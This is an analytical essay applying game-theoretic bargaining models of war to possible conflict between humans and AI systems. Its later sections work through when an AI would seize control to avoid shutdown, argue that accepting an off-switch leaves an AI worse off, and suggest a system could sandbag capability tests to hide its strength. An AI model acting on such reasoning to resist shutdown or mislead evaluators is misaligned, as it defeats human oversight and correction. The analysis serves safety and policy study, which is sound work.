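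Vanderschraaf's model gives self-interested people a reason to protect those who are temporarily helpless. Eriksson objects that this reason disappears once people can identify those who will always be helpless. A producer who shares with such a person will never get anything back, and producers would all do better under a rule that excluded that person. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the claim that a bargain can't protect the vulnerable from the claim that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's model counters the first claim but not the second.

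Mutual advantage therefore seems to explain well why equals restrain themselves, but not everything they owe to others. One way to extend it is to allow for altruistic contractors. The philosopher Andrew Cohen suggests that they could protect those who can't bargain for themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties toward his dog, Rosko. Jane then has a self-interested reason not to hurt Rosko. That reason depends on Bob caring about Rosko and having enough to offer her, so their agreement wouldn't protect a stray dog.

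## Hidden strength and disagreement about the odds

An agent that keeps the peace to serve its own goals relies on its estimate of its chances in a fight, and its rival may estimate those chances very differently.

### How optimism closes the bargaining range

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 0.7 probability of winning. Each would still lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight and will accept no less. The pool holds only 100, so no division satisfies both.

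To state the condition in general, let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and r be B's estimate of its own chance, with a and b again as their costs of conflict. A demands at least p − a and B demands at least r − b. Both demands fit within the pool only if

p + r − 1 ≤ a + b.

True chances of winning add up to 1, so the left side measures how far the two estimates overshoot. A settlement is possible only if the overshoot is no larger than the total cost of fighting. With costs of 10 each, A and B can still settle if both put their chances at 0.55, but the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. At 0.6 each, only an equal split is acceptable to both, and at 0.7 no split is. If fighting costs each side only 1, estimates of 0.52 are enough to prevent a settlement.

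Two agents can both be too optimistic without either reasoning badly. Suppose each is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and knows only its own strength. Equally strong agents each win half the time against each other, and a strong agent beats a weak one 90 percent of the time. A strong agent therefore estimates its chance of winning at 70 percent, the average of 50 and 90. A weak agent estimates its chance at 30 percent.

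| A | B | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A's true chance | Who prefers a fight to an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | **Strong** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Both |
| **Strong** | **Weak** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | A |
| **Weak** | **Strong** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | B |
| **Weak** | **Weak** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Neither |

### Why talking does not fix it

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon accepts that such disagreements matter but asks how rational leaders could have them. Nationalist feeling might distort their estimates, or the question might be so complex that analysts with the same facts reach different answers. He treats both as failures of full rationality because he agrees with the economist John Harsanyi that rational agents with the same information should reach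 the same estimate. The remaining explanation is that leaders have private information, such as military secrets or knowledge of what an ally will do.

Private information isn't a complete explanation either. A leader with secrets should realize that the other side has them too, and that an estimate based on only one side's information is unreliable. If both sides pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could settle, so Fearon asks what stops them from sharing.

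He answers that each side wants to avoid a war but also wants a good deal. Suppose A and B announce their strength and divide the pool according to the odds the announcements imply. If A is honest, a weak B that admits its weakness gets 10 from a strong A and 50 from a weak one, for an average of 30. If it claims to be strong, it gets 50 or 90, for an average of 70. Every weak agent would therefore claim to be strong, and A would learn nothing from the claim.

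The same problem arises when the rivals agree on the odds but one hides how much it minds the damage from war. In Fearon's model, A can seize part of what is in dispute, and B then decides whether to fight. Letting B first announce what it would fight for changes nothing, because whatever B really intended, it would make whichever announcement led A to take the least.

Fearon finds this in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already predicted some "blustering" from St. Petersburg. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how fully Germany supported Austria because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the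 need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

A rival sometimes hides its strength instead of exaggerating it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 0.95, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.45, which rules out a settlement unless their combined losses from war would equal at least 45 percent of the value of what was at stake. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved in the previous decade. It repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned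 to win would have made winning less likely. The case fits this kind of concealment well, though Fearon admits that nobody had worked out the theory in detail.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A claim to be strong is more convincing if a weak agent would not dare to make it. States therefore try to back their claims with actions a weak state would be less willing to take, such as building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break.

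A costly signal of strength has to hurt the weak more than the strong, and a real risk of war does. In the example above, a strong agent expects 60 from a fight and a weak one expects 20. Suppose B's claim to be strong sometimes starts a war, and otherwise gets B the share it claims. A weak B then prefers honesty only if the risk of war is above 80 percent, whereas a strong B makes the claim whatever the risk. If claiming strength won B a smaller share, a smaller risk would be enough to keep a weak B honest, but the example shows why Fearon thinks costly signals can make war more likely. He adds that a state may fight to be believed. Finland and the Chechens, for instance, may have fought much larger opponents partly to show that they were hard to subdue.

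Animals can often judge each other's strength without fighting. Red deer stags competing for females roar at each other and may then walk side by side, and many contests end before a fight because one stag leaves. Roaring is tiring, so an exhausted stag can't keep up with a fresh one, and walking in parallel lets each judge the other's size. The most evenly matched rivals learn the least from these displays and are the most likely to need a fight to find out who is stronger.

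Assessment works for stags because their strength is visible, hard to fake and no less useful once a rival has seen it. A secret weapon or a war plan has none of these qualities. But two equal states that learn the odds can agree to divide a territory, which two equal stags can't do with a group of females.

### Whether a rival's willingness to fight should change your mind

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational agents who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree." If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, the two estimates must be equal. So two such rivals could not each openly put their own chance of winning at 70 percent.

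Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, build on this idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to a contest, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice seems to have good odds with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will refuse unless he has at least a 4, and then Alice's 4 can at best tie. Both should therefore refuse with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie too, so they should also refuse with a 5. Two players with sixes would pay the fee only to tie, so rational players never hold the contest.

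The strong agents in the table can reason like this too. Suppose a fight happens only if both agents choose it, and either can have an equal split instead. A weak B would take the split, so a strong A could only end up fighting a strong B. A's chance of winning that fight is 0.5, not 0.7, which makes the fight worth 40, less than an equal split, so A should settle. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause war in any game of this kind, and they extend the result to some agents who process information imperfectly.

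The weak point is the assumption that war happens only if both sides choose to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, object that this lets one side impose peace on an opponent who prefers to fight. They conclude that mutual optimism can explain war between rational actors. Their objection is especially strong for takeover attempts, which the victim can't decline. If a strong A can attack without B's consent, it may be facing either kind of B, so its estimate of 0.7 is correct given what it knows, and attacking is worth 60.

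In the example, strong agents would then reject an equal split whoever they faced, and war would result in three cases out of four. In two of those three, only one side is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue more generally in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. They take this as evidence against mutual optimism as an explanation for war. But it doesn't refute Fearon's main claim, because hidden strength still causes the wars in the example.

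### What no bargaining procedure can do

A procedure with several rounds of bargaining or a mediator might do better than a crude offer of an equal split. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask whether any procedure could guarantee peace if each side can still reject the result and fight.

Whether rivals can be sure of avoiding war depends on what they are hiding. If they know the odds and hide only their costs of conflict, an arbitrator can offer each a share equal to its chance of winning. Each prefers that to war, however small its costs. Many other procedures still lead to war, because the side making the offers may offer too little in the hope that its rival won't fight.

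Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose some procedure always kept the peace between A and B. A weak agent could then act like a strong one without risking war, so it would pretend to be strong unless it received as much on average. A strong agent would fight unless it received at least 60. A and B must therefore each receive at least 60 on average, whether weak or strong. The pool holds only 100, so no procedure can guarantee peace in this example.

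The general condition is like the one for open disagreement. A procedure that always keeps the peace exists only if the total cost of fighting, as a share of the prize, is at least as large as the overshoot, the amount by which the strongest possible A's and the strongest possible B's estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. Here the overshoot is 0.4. If fighting cost each side 20 instead of 10, an equal split would satisfy everyone. An equal split would also work if an outside power added 20 to the pool, so that A and B got 60 each. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organization might pay such a subsidy, though when the cost of fighting is low, the subsidy could be nearly as large as the prize.

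The result shows that peace can't be guaranteed, but not how often war will happen. It also depends on a weak agent being able to pass for a strong one.

### Whether very capable agents could share their secrets

If agents could prove their strength without using up resources or weakening themselves, strong ones would do so, and their rivals could assume that any agent that offered no proof was weak. Very capable AI systems might seem able to prove their strength this way and then divide the pool according to the odds.

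A and B would not have to agree on the odds beforehand. They could fight over 1 percent of the pool, or simulate the war many times, and divide the rest according to the results. If each believes it would win 70 percent of the time, each expects 70 from the simulations and only 60 from a real war. If the simulations show that the true figure is 50 percent, neither has a reason to reject an equal split.

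But an accurate simulation needs the secrets as inputs. Whatever stops A from telling B about a weapon may also stop A from including it in a simulation that B can inspect. A system that is good at detecting lies may face one that is equally good at lying, and even source code offered as proof could be forged. The two might also disagree about how to design the simulation, since each would favor the version in which it does best. Both would gain from a safe way to share the facts, but that doesn't mean one exists.

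Jesse Clifton and colleagues considered two methods that might let agents prove their strength without losing it. One is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals a secret only if the other has committed not to exploit it. Suppose A has a weapon that gives it a 0.8 chance of winning while B is unprepared, but only 0.5 once B knows about it. B doesn't know the weapon exists and thinks the odds are even. A demands at least 70, and B will give up at most 60. If A shows B the weapon without such a commitment, A still gets at most 60, so it prefers to fight.

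Now suppose B first binds itself to give A 80 if A can show that it has such a weapon. A gets 80 instead of the 70 it expects from war, and B keeps 20 instead of 10. This works only if B can't break its word after seeing the weapon. By asking for the arrangement, A also alerts B that there is something to look for, though asking would reveal less if all agents made such arrangements routinely.

The other method is inspection by copies. B makes a copy of itself, which examines A's systems in a sealed environment and reports only what the two agents need in order to bargain, such as A's chance of winning. A then deletes the copy, so B never learns how the weapon works. Human inspectors can't keep the secret this way, because they remember what they saw. B would still need to know that A had not staged the inspection, and A would need to know that B had not built the copy to smuggle out more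 than a number. Even if the copy is honest and reports only that A's chance of winning is 0.8, B learns that A has an advantage B had not counted on.

### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein expects information failures to be unusually likely between humans and AI systems. Researchers measure AI systems mainly with benchmarks, but nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. The conflict might be mostly over data and control of the internet, where there is little history to learn from, and biological or chemical weapons might not affect an AI system. AI systems also make decisions much faster than people do. Developers can't fully explain how these systems reach their goals, and the systems' behavior can change unpredictably outside the conditions they were tested in. There has also been no earlier war between humans and AI systems to learn from.

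These are reasons to think the odds would be hard to estimate, but the two sides could be equally unsure without disagreeing. Goldstein recognizes this and gives three further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI systems may analyze evidence so differently that they reach different conclusions from the same facts. Each side may bluff, and bluffs have more effect when nobody knows much. Humans may also be overconfident, because many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents and might assume that they will always obey.

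Overconfidence of this kind leaves little room for a deal. If humans are certain of winning and expect to lose only 10 by fighting, they will demand at least 90. If AI systems also expect to lose 10 by fighting, they will accept the remaining 10 only if they put their own chance of winning at 0.2 or less. Goldstein thinks the problem may be more basic, since people who see AI systems as tools may not consider bargaining with them at all.

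He recommends better monitoring of AI capabilities and designing AI systems to analyze information more as humans do. The second measure could reduce honest disagreement, but it would not remove the motive to bluff. Monitoring would help most if AI systems could not influence the results. A system that expected a conflict might have the same reason Japan had in 1904 to let its rival underestimate it, and could deliberately do badly on capability tests.

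## First-strike advantage and shifting power

Two agents who know each other's strength exactly may still fight, because either may later have a reason to break any agreement they make. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, neither of whom has a secret or misjudges the odds. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can count on the other to keep it.

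Long civil wars suggest that fear of broken promises can keep real conflicts going. Hidden strength should matter less as a war goes on, because each side learns from the fighting what the other can do. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years, both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. These figures don't prove that fear of broken promises kept the fighters going, but ignorance of each other's strength is a poor explanation for wars this long.

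### When attacking is better whatever the rival does

The gunslingers' problem has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and moderately powerful AI systems. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI systems get more by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), and the same is true for humans. So both attack, and they get a total of 2,000 instead of the 6,000 they would have gotten if neither had attacked.

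Four assumptions produce these payoffs:

1. An attack can pay, because a successful attacker can use resources that its rival would have consumed.
2. Attacks destroy value through spending on weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. A one-sided attack reduces the total from 6,000 to 5,000.
3. Offense has an advantage over defense, so an agent does better by attacking than by waiting and having to defend itself.
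4. Two attacks destroy more than one, because both sides have invested in offensive force.

The model treats humans as a single player, but Salib and Goldstein also explain how a few people could start a conflict that endangers everyone. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. A company that shuts down a system whose goals differ from its own keeps the benefit of replacing that system with a better one. But the system might retaliate against anyone it expects to take the company's side, which could be all of humanity. Threatening to punish the system would do little to deter it, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

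Salib and Goldstein point out that the type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs. In one variant they lower the payoff from a one-sided attack to 3,999, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If that payoff falls below 3,000, the order changes and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which trust is enough to keep the peace.

The more tempting a surprise attack is, the more the agents need to trust each other. If the payoff from a one-sided attack is 2,500, each must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back. At 2,999, each must be 99.9 percent confident, which is hardly easier to achieve than solving the prisoner's dilemma. A successful attacker in this model keeps whatever survives, so the payoff is below 3,000 only if surprise attacks often fail or destroy more than half of the total.

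### When both sides want to strike first

Suppose A and B are dividing a pool worth 100. They are evenly matched in an open fight, but either would have a 0.65 chance of winning the whole pool if it struck first. Each would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 from striking first. No division satisfies both, because that would take 110. Under an equal split, both would rather attack. If A gets 55, B gets 45 and would still rather attack.

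In general, let f be A's win probability if it strikes first, g be B's if it strikes first, and a and b be their costs of conflict as fractions of the pool. A division that removes both sides' reason to strike exists only if

f + g − 1 ≤ a + b.

Here the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.20. If striking first gave each agent only a 0.60 chance, an equal split would be just enough to keep the peace. Higher costs would also make peace easier to keep. If fighting cost each side 20, each would expect 45 from striking first at the original odds, and any share for A between 45 and 55 would prevent an attack.

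The condition has the same form as the one for two overconfident agents. Sharing what they know could let overconfident agents settle, but it wouldn't help A and B, who already agree about everything, including that whoever attacks first has the advantage. Their relative strength doesn't change the total. If A would win 80 percent of open fights and striking first added 5 percentage points to either side's chance, A would expect an 85 percent chance of winning by striking first and B would expect 25 percent, which again adds up to 110.

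Powell emphasizes that even with a large first-strike advantage, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. This is true in the example too, because any actual war has only one first striker. If A strikes first, A expects 55 and B expects 35 − 10 = 25, so both would be better off if A took 60 and B took 40. But B could then get 55 by striking first, and since B can't commit not to, A can't rely on B to keep the agreement.

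Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) for their assumption that offense has the advantage. They summarize Jervis as arguing that rational actors prefer to act offensively when conditions seem to favor offense and nobody can tell offensive positions from defensive ones. The formula above covers only the advantage of offense. It leaves out the difficulty of telling the positions apart, which matters because B may want more weapons purely to protect itself. If those weapons would also help B attack, A sees itself in more danger and has more reason to strike first. Jervis's argument also concerns how conditions seem to the actors, so if A and B each wrongly believed that striking first would give it a 0.65 chance, they would have the same reason to attack as if the belief were true.

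A first-strike advantage can also be seen as a sudden change in the odds. If A holds back and B strikes, A's chance of winning falls from 0.65 to 0.35. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Powell with showing that this is equivalent to a large, rapid power shift, in which an agent must either fight now or let its advantage pass to its rival.

### Fighting before the odds get worse

Other power shifts take years, as one side's economy or army grows faster than the other's. Suppose the pool yields 100 now and 100 in each of the next ten periods, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. B's chance of winning is 0.5 now but will fall to 0.2 by the next period and stay there. A war still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

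If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning 1,100, so it expects 550 − 10 = 540. If it keeps the peace until its chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, it can then expect 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = 190 from a war over the ten remaining periods, and A, knowing this, will offer no more than 190. Even if B also receives all of today's 100, peace is worth at most 290 to it. The figure would be 310 if B were the better bargainer and kept everything saved by avoiding the later war. Both figures are below 540, so B attacks now.

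A fair agreement would be better for both. B could take all of today's 100 and then 45 in each later period, which would give each of them a total of 550. A expects only 540 from a war. But once A is stronger, it can offer B 19 per period instead of 45, and B will do no better by fighting. A would then end up with 810. A can't solve this by compensating B in advance, because B would need 350 today and only 100 is available.

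Powell describes this as a general problem. To avoid a war, the side that is weaker for now must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could gain by fighting. If power shifts far and fast enough, the weaker side will later want to break that promise. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger, which political scientists call a preventive war. Fearon attributes preventive wars between rational states to this inability to commit, rather than to the growth in power itself. B can have reason to attack because A will be able to demand more later, even if B doesn't fear that A will attack.

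Making war more costly helps little in this example. If the cost to each side rises from 10 to 100, war now is worth 450 to B. But B's later threat to fight is also weaker, so A can offer B less, and peace is worth at most 200. The cost would have to reach 450 before B preferred peace, whereas in the first-strike case doubling it from 10 to 20 was enough.

### Why speed matters

Suppose B's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but by only 0.03 in each of the ten later periods. A can now keep the peace by giving B 80 today, 74 in the next period, and 6 less each period after that until B gets 26, followed by 10 in the last period. These payments add up to 540, which is what B expects from fighting at the start. A would add a little to make B strictly prefer peace. Neither has to trust a distant promise, because if A fails to pay, B can attack at once, while it is still strong enough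 for that to be worthwhile.

If B's chance of winning falls by more than 0.05 between today and the next period, today's 100 is too little to compensate B. The limit is lower when there are more later periods. With 100 of them instead of ten, a drop of more than 0.005 would make B attack. Agents who care about a very long future may therefore fight because of a decline that looks slow.

According to Goldstein, the political scientist Jack Levy argued that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leading one. The example doesn't support this. If B's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6, B will still be the stronger side, but war now is worth 870 to it and peace is worth at most 690. Levy may still be right about real leaders, who might fear being overtaken more than getting a smaller share. He also argued that fast shifts are dangerous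 because leaders treat the speed of a rival's growth as a sign of how far ahead it will end up, and because they have less time to find allies, build up their own strength or reach an accommodation.

Goldstein takes several historical examples from this literature. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Some scholars argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to keep Russia from growing stronger. Levy's list of sudden shifts that made war more likely includes Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked. Fearon also uses the Russo-Japanese War as an example of hidden strength, so shifting power and hidden strength may both have caused it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

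Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that such theories don't explain how wars end. If B attacks because it can't trust A's promises, it is unclear why B would trust them after some fighting, unless one side has been destroyed. This gap is serious for a theory of ordinary wars, which often end in a settlement, but it matters less for takeover attempts, which aim to leave the rival unable to resist.

### Rapid gains in AI capability

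Goldstein thinks power shifts are especially likely between humans and AI systems, with humans as the declining side, for three reasons. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities also seem to emerge suddenly, so that larger models can do tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. And if AI systems help improve AI systems, each improvement could speed up the next.

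Of these, scaling laws are the weakest evidence of a dangerous shift. They describe prediction error, which is no better a guide to the odds of a war than a benchmark score. They also describe steady progress, and Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues that rational agents may be able to bargain their way through continuous shifts. Sudden new abilities and self-improvement are more worrying because they could change the odds faster than the two sides can adjust the division. But if humans and AI systems are dividing a very long future, the example above suggests that even steady progress could be too fast.

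Humans may also use AI systems they control to strengthen their own side, in which case the odds in a conflict would change less than AI capabilities do. The change would depend on how fast those systems improve compared with opposing ones.

If humans expect to lose their advantage, any promise they make today to protect AI systems is hard to believe. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans would have a strong incentive to attack while they can still win, since waiting would at best mean making large concessions later. The AI systems can foresee this. Goldstein notes that a rising power that expects a preventive attack may strike first, so a shift in power can lead either side to start a war.

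Sometimes the agreement itself would shift power. Powell's examples are the bargaining over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and over the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever gives up such territory will be weaker in the next dispute. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system in the same way. Suppose B is an AI system with even odds of winning a fight now, and A offers it a generous share of the future if it accepts an off-switch that reduces its chance of winning to zero. Once B has accepted, A can withdraw the offer. B can then count on at most today's 100, which is less than the 540 it expects from fighting.

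Power shifts caused by AI could also lead human governments to fight each other. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds, mostly because of commitment problems. If the winner could impose its will on everyone else, the loser would have almost no chance in a later war, and no promise by the leader could make up for that. But a state that is behind has this reason to attack only if it believes that the race will be that decisive and that an attack could stop the leader in time.

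### When an AI system would choose confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI system would rather seize control than go on accepting the risk of shutdown. The system gets a reward of 1 in each period that it operates. In each period, there is a chance q that humans will shut it down for good. It values later rewards less than earlier ones, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) for each period it has to wait. A takeover costs it C and the current period's reward, but it is then safe forever. The two options are worth

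cooperation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

takeover: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

A patient system with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period values cooperation at about 50.25 and takeover at 99 minus its cost. It therefore attempts a takeover if the cost is below about 48.75 periods of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, the cost must be below 3.74. A very impatient system with γ = 0.5 would not attempt a takeover even if it cost nothing and the risk of shutdown were 50 percent. Saklakov also proves that for any fixed cost and any positive risk of shutdown, a sufficiently patient system prefers takeover.

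Saklakov claims more broadly that almost any misaligned system has an incentive to take over. He bases this on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that in many settings, the best strategy for most goals is to avoid shutdown. But a system that wants to avoid shutdown won't necessarily take over to do so, because a takeover could leave it worse off. In Saklakov's own example, the patient system leaves humans in control if a takeover would reduce its payoff by 50, even though it cares nothing about them.

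Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If the system would lose by attempting a takeover, humans can trust it and both sides can keep the peace. If it would gain or break even, he concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans will expect an attack and try to shut the system down first. He calls his proof informal, and the break-even case depends on an extra assumption that a system with nothing to lose will fight. Without that assumption, peace can still be a Nash equilibrium, because a system that gains nothing by switching to takeover has no reason to switch.

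Peace is also not guaranteed when the system would lose by attacking, because Saklakov accepts that humans who wrongly suspect it may still shut it down first. His model fixes the risk of shutdown, but in practice it would depend on how much humans fear the system. If they reduced the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, the largest loss the patient system would accept to take over would fall from 48.75 to about 8. If fear led them to raise the risk to 5 percent, that loss would rise to about 82.

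For roughly equal agents, Saklakov's most important assumption is that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that the patient system has an even chance of success and that humans shut it down if it fails. Even before subtracting its cost, an attempt is then worth 49.5, less than the 50.25 the system expects from cooperation, so the system would hold back. The results therefore apply best to a system that can already overpower humanity.

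Saklakov also assumes that the system's chances don't improve with time, which implies that it should attempt a takeover immediately or never. A system like those Goldstein describes would grow stronger while it waited. In the power-shift example, peace is worth at least 810 to A, the rising side, compared with 540 for a war now. A would therefore hold back for now regardless of what it intended to do later, so its restraint gives B no evidence of how A will treat it once A is stronger.

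## What can make an agreement hold

B can rely on A's promise only if A will still have a reason to keep it once A is stronger. An arrangement that provides this reason would make the promise a credible commitment, which others can expect A to keep because breaking it would be impossible or unprofitable.

### Repetition

Suppose humans and AI systems play Salib and Goldstein's game repeatedly, with no known last round. In each round, each side gets 3,000 if both refrain from attacking, 1,000 if both attack, and 5,000 if it attacks alone. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy of refraining until the other side attacks and then attacking in every later round.

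Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. Permanent peace is worth 3,000/(1 − δ). An attack brings 5,000 now and 1,000 in every later round. Peace is at least as good if

3,000 ≥ 5,000(1 − δ) + 1,000δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. The threat of permanent retaliation therefore keeps the peace if the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. A and B's payoffs of 60, 50 and 40 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma give the same threshold.

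*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) reviews this and other ways to reach cooperation. One alternative to grim trigger is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Unlike grim trigger, it does not punish a single breach forever. It did well in tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

According to a group of results called the folk theorem, players who interact repeatedly and are patient enough can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it would get if all the others tried to make it as badly off as possible. A very unequal division between A and B can therefore be as stable as an equal one, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. Cooperation of this kind can also collapse suddenly. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's model of players on a social network, a gradual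 change in conditions took the cooperating group from everyone to no one.

### When nobody is left to retaliate

Grim trigger works only if the victim of an attack can still fight back, which a takeover attempt is meant to prevent. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the same point about nuclear war, which would happen only once.

Suppose the victim of a surprise attack can still retaliate with probability s. If it can't, the attacker gets 5,000 in every later round as well. Peace is then at least as good as attacking only if

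s × δ ≥ 0.5.

If s is 0.6, each agent must value the next round at least 0.83 times as much as the present one for the agreement to hold. If s is below 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because a patient agent also puts more value on what it would keep after a successful takeover.

### Forces that survive an attack

B can make retaliation more likely by keeping forces that A can't destroy in a first strike. Nuclear strategists call this a second-strike capability. Salib and Goldstein mention Russia's "Dead Hand," a system that could launch nuclear weapons automatically even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

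Such a force can deter A without being able to defeat it, by making victory less valuable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a surprise attack succeeds 70 percent of the time and is worth 60 to A, compared with 50 for peace. Suppose B has a device that would destroy 30 of the 100 units A wins, but works only half the time. This reduces the value of an attack by 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, to 49.5, so A does better to keep the peace. An attacker that is certain to win expects 90, so the device would have to destroy more than 40 units on average to deter it.

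For this reason, Salib and Goldstein think that even an unreliable off-switch for AI systems could help prevent a conflict. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, because they argue AI systems would lose far more than people would. This difference would shrink as people came to depend on AI.

A has to know about the device and believe that it would survive an attack. B also has to be willing to use it after losing, when doing so would recover nothing. An automatic device solves this problem but can go off by mistake. With a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years is about 40 percent. The device may also cause an attack if A finds a way to disable it, since A would then have a reason to strike before B could repair it.

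### Monitoring

Retaliation also deters less if it comes late. If B takes ten rounds to notice that A is cheating, A collects 5,000 in each of those rounds, and the weight on the next round must be at least 0.93 instead of 0.5 for peace to hold. B has to detect a takeover attempt while A is still preparing it, because noticing it after it has succeeded is no use.

Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AI systems to record how they use computing power, report to regulators and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They would deny AI systems broad privacy rights because privacy could hide the development of dangerous abilities. Secret preparations often do no immediate harm, so Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system escape control.

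However, monitoring can make an attack easier. An inspector who learns where B keeps its retaliatory forces also learns what A would have to destroy to keep B from striking back. B may therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection even if it isn't cheating. Inspection by copies would avoid this problem if both sides could trust it, because the copies would report a conclusion and keep the details secret.

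### Courts and other enforcers

A third party strong enough to punish both sides can make their promises credible. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a sale. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they don't trade. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating leaves each of them with 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

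Salib and Goldstein think a non-aggression contract between an AI system and the company that made it would be worthless. If the system broke the contract by disempowering humanity, no working court would remain to hear the case. More generally, the parties can't credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institution that enforces their promises. An enforcer would have to be strong enough to survive an attack by either side. Hobbes wanted such a ruler, but a ruler that strong could also seize everything for itself.

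### Small steps

When no court can enforce an exchange, the parties can break it into smaller ones. Suppose A and B each have 30 units of something, and every unit is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other. If A hands over everything first, B has no reason to send anything back. If they take turns handing over one unit at a time, B can still keep its tenth unit after receiving A's, which saves it 1. But A will then stop, and B will lose the remaining 20 exchanges, each worth a net gain of 1.

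B loses nothing by keeping the last unit. If A expects this, A has no reason to hand over its own last unit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Cooperation breaks down in the same way when both sides know which encounter is the last. To avoid this, the parties need either something beyond the exchange that both want to keep, or an exchange with no clear last step.

Disarmament can work in a similar way. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe work by Deng and Conitzer in which players take turns giving up some of their possible actions before a game they will play only once. Each player must see that the other has taken a step before taking its own, and neither may ever gain by stopping. A sequence of steps that meets these conditions doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard in general. But cooperation is always possible if the players can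 give up choosing their actions at random. AI agents might do this by taking turns adding lines of code that rule out such choices.

Small steps can also make it safer to appease a stronger rival. *The Slippery Slope of Concession*, by Michele Boldrin and David Levine, addresses the common worry that each concession will lead to another demand. According to Phys.org's *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict*, they prove that, under certain conditions, a series of small concessions can always prevent a conflict. Both sides expect further concessions from the start, so a new demand is not a betrayal.

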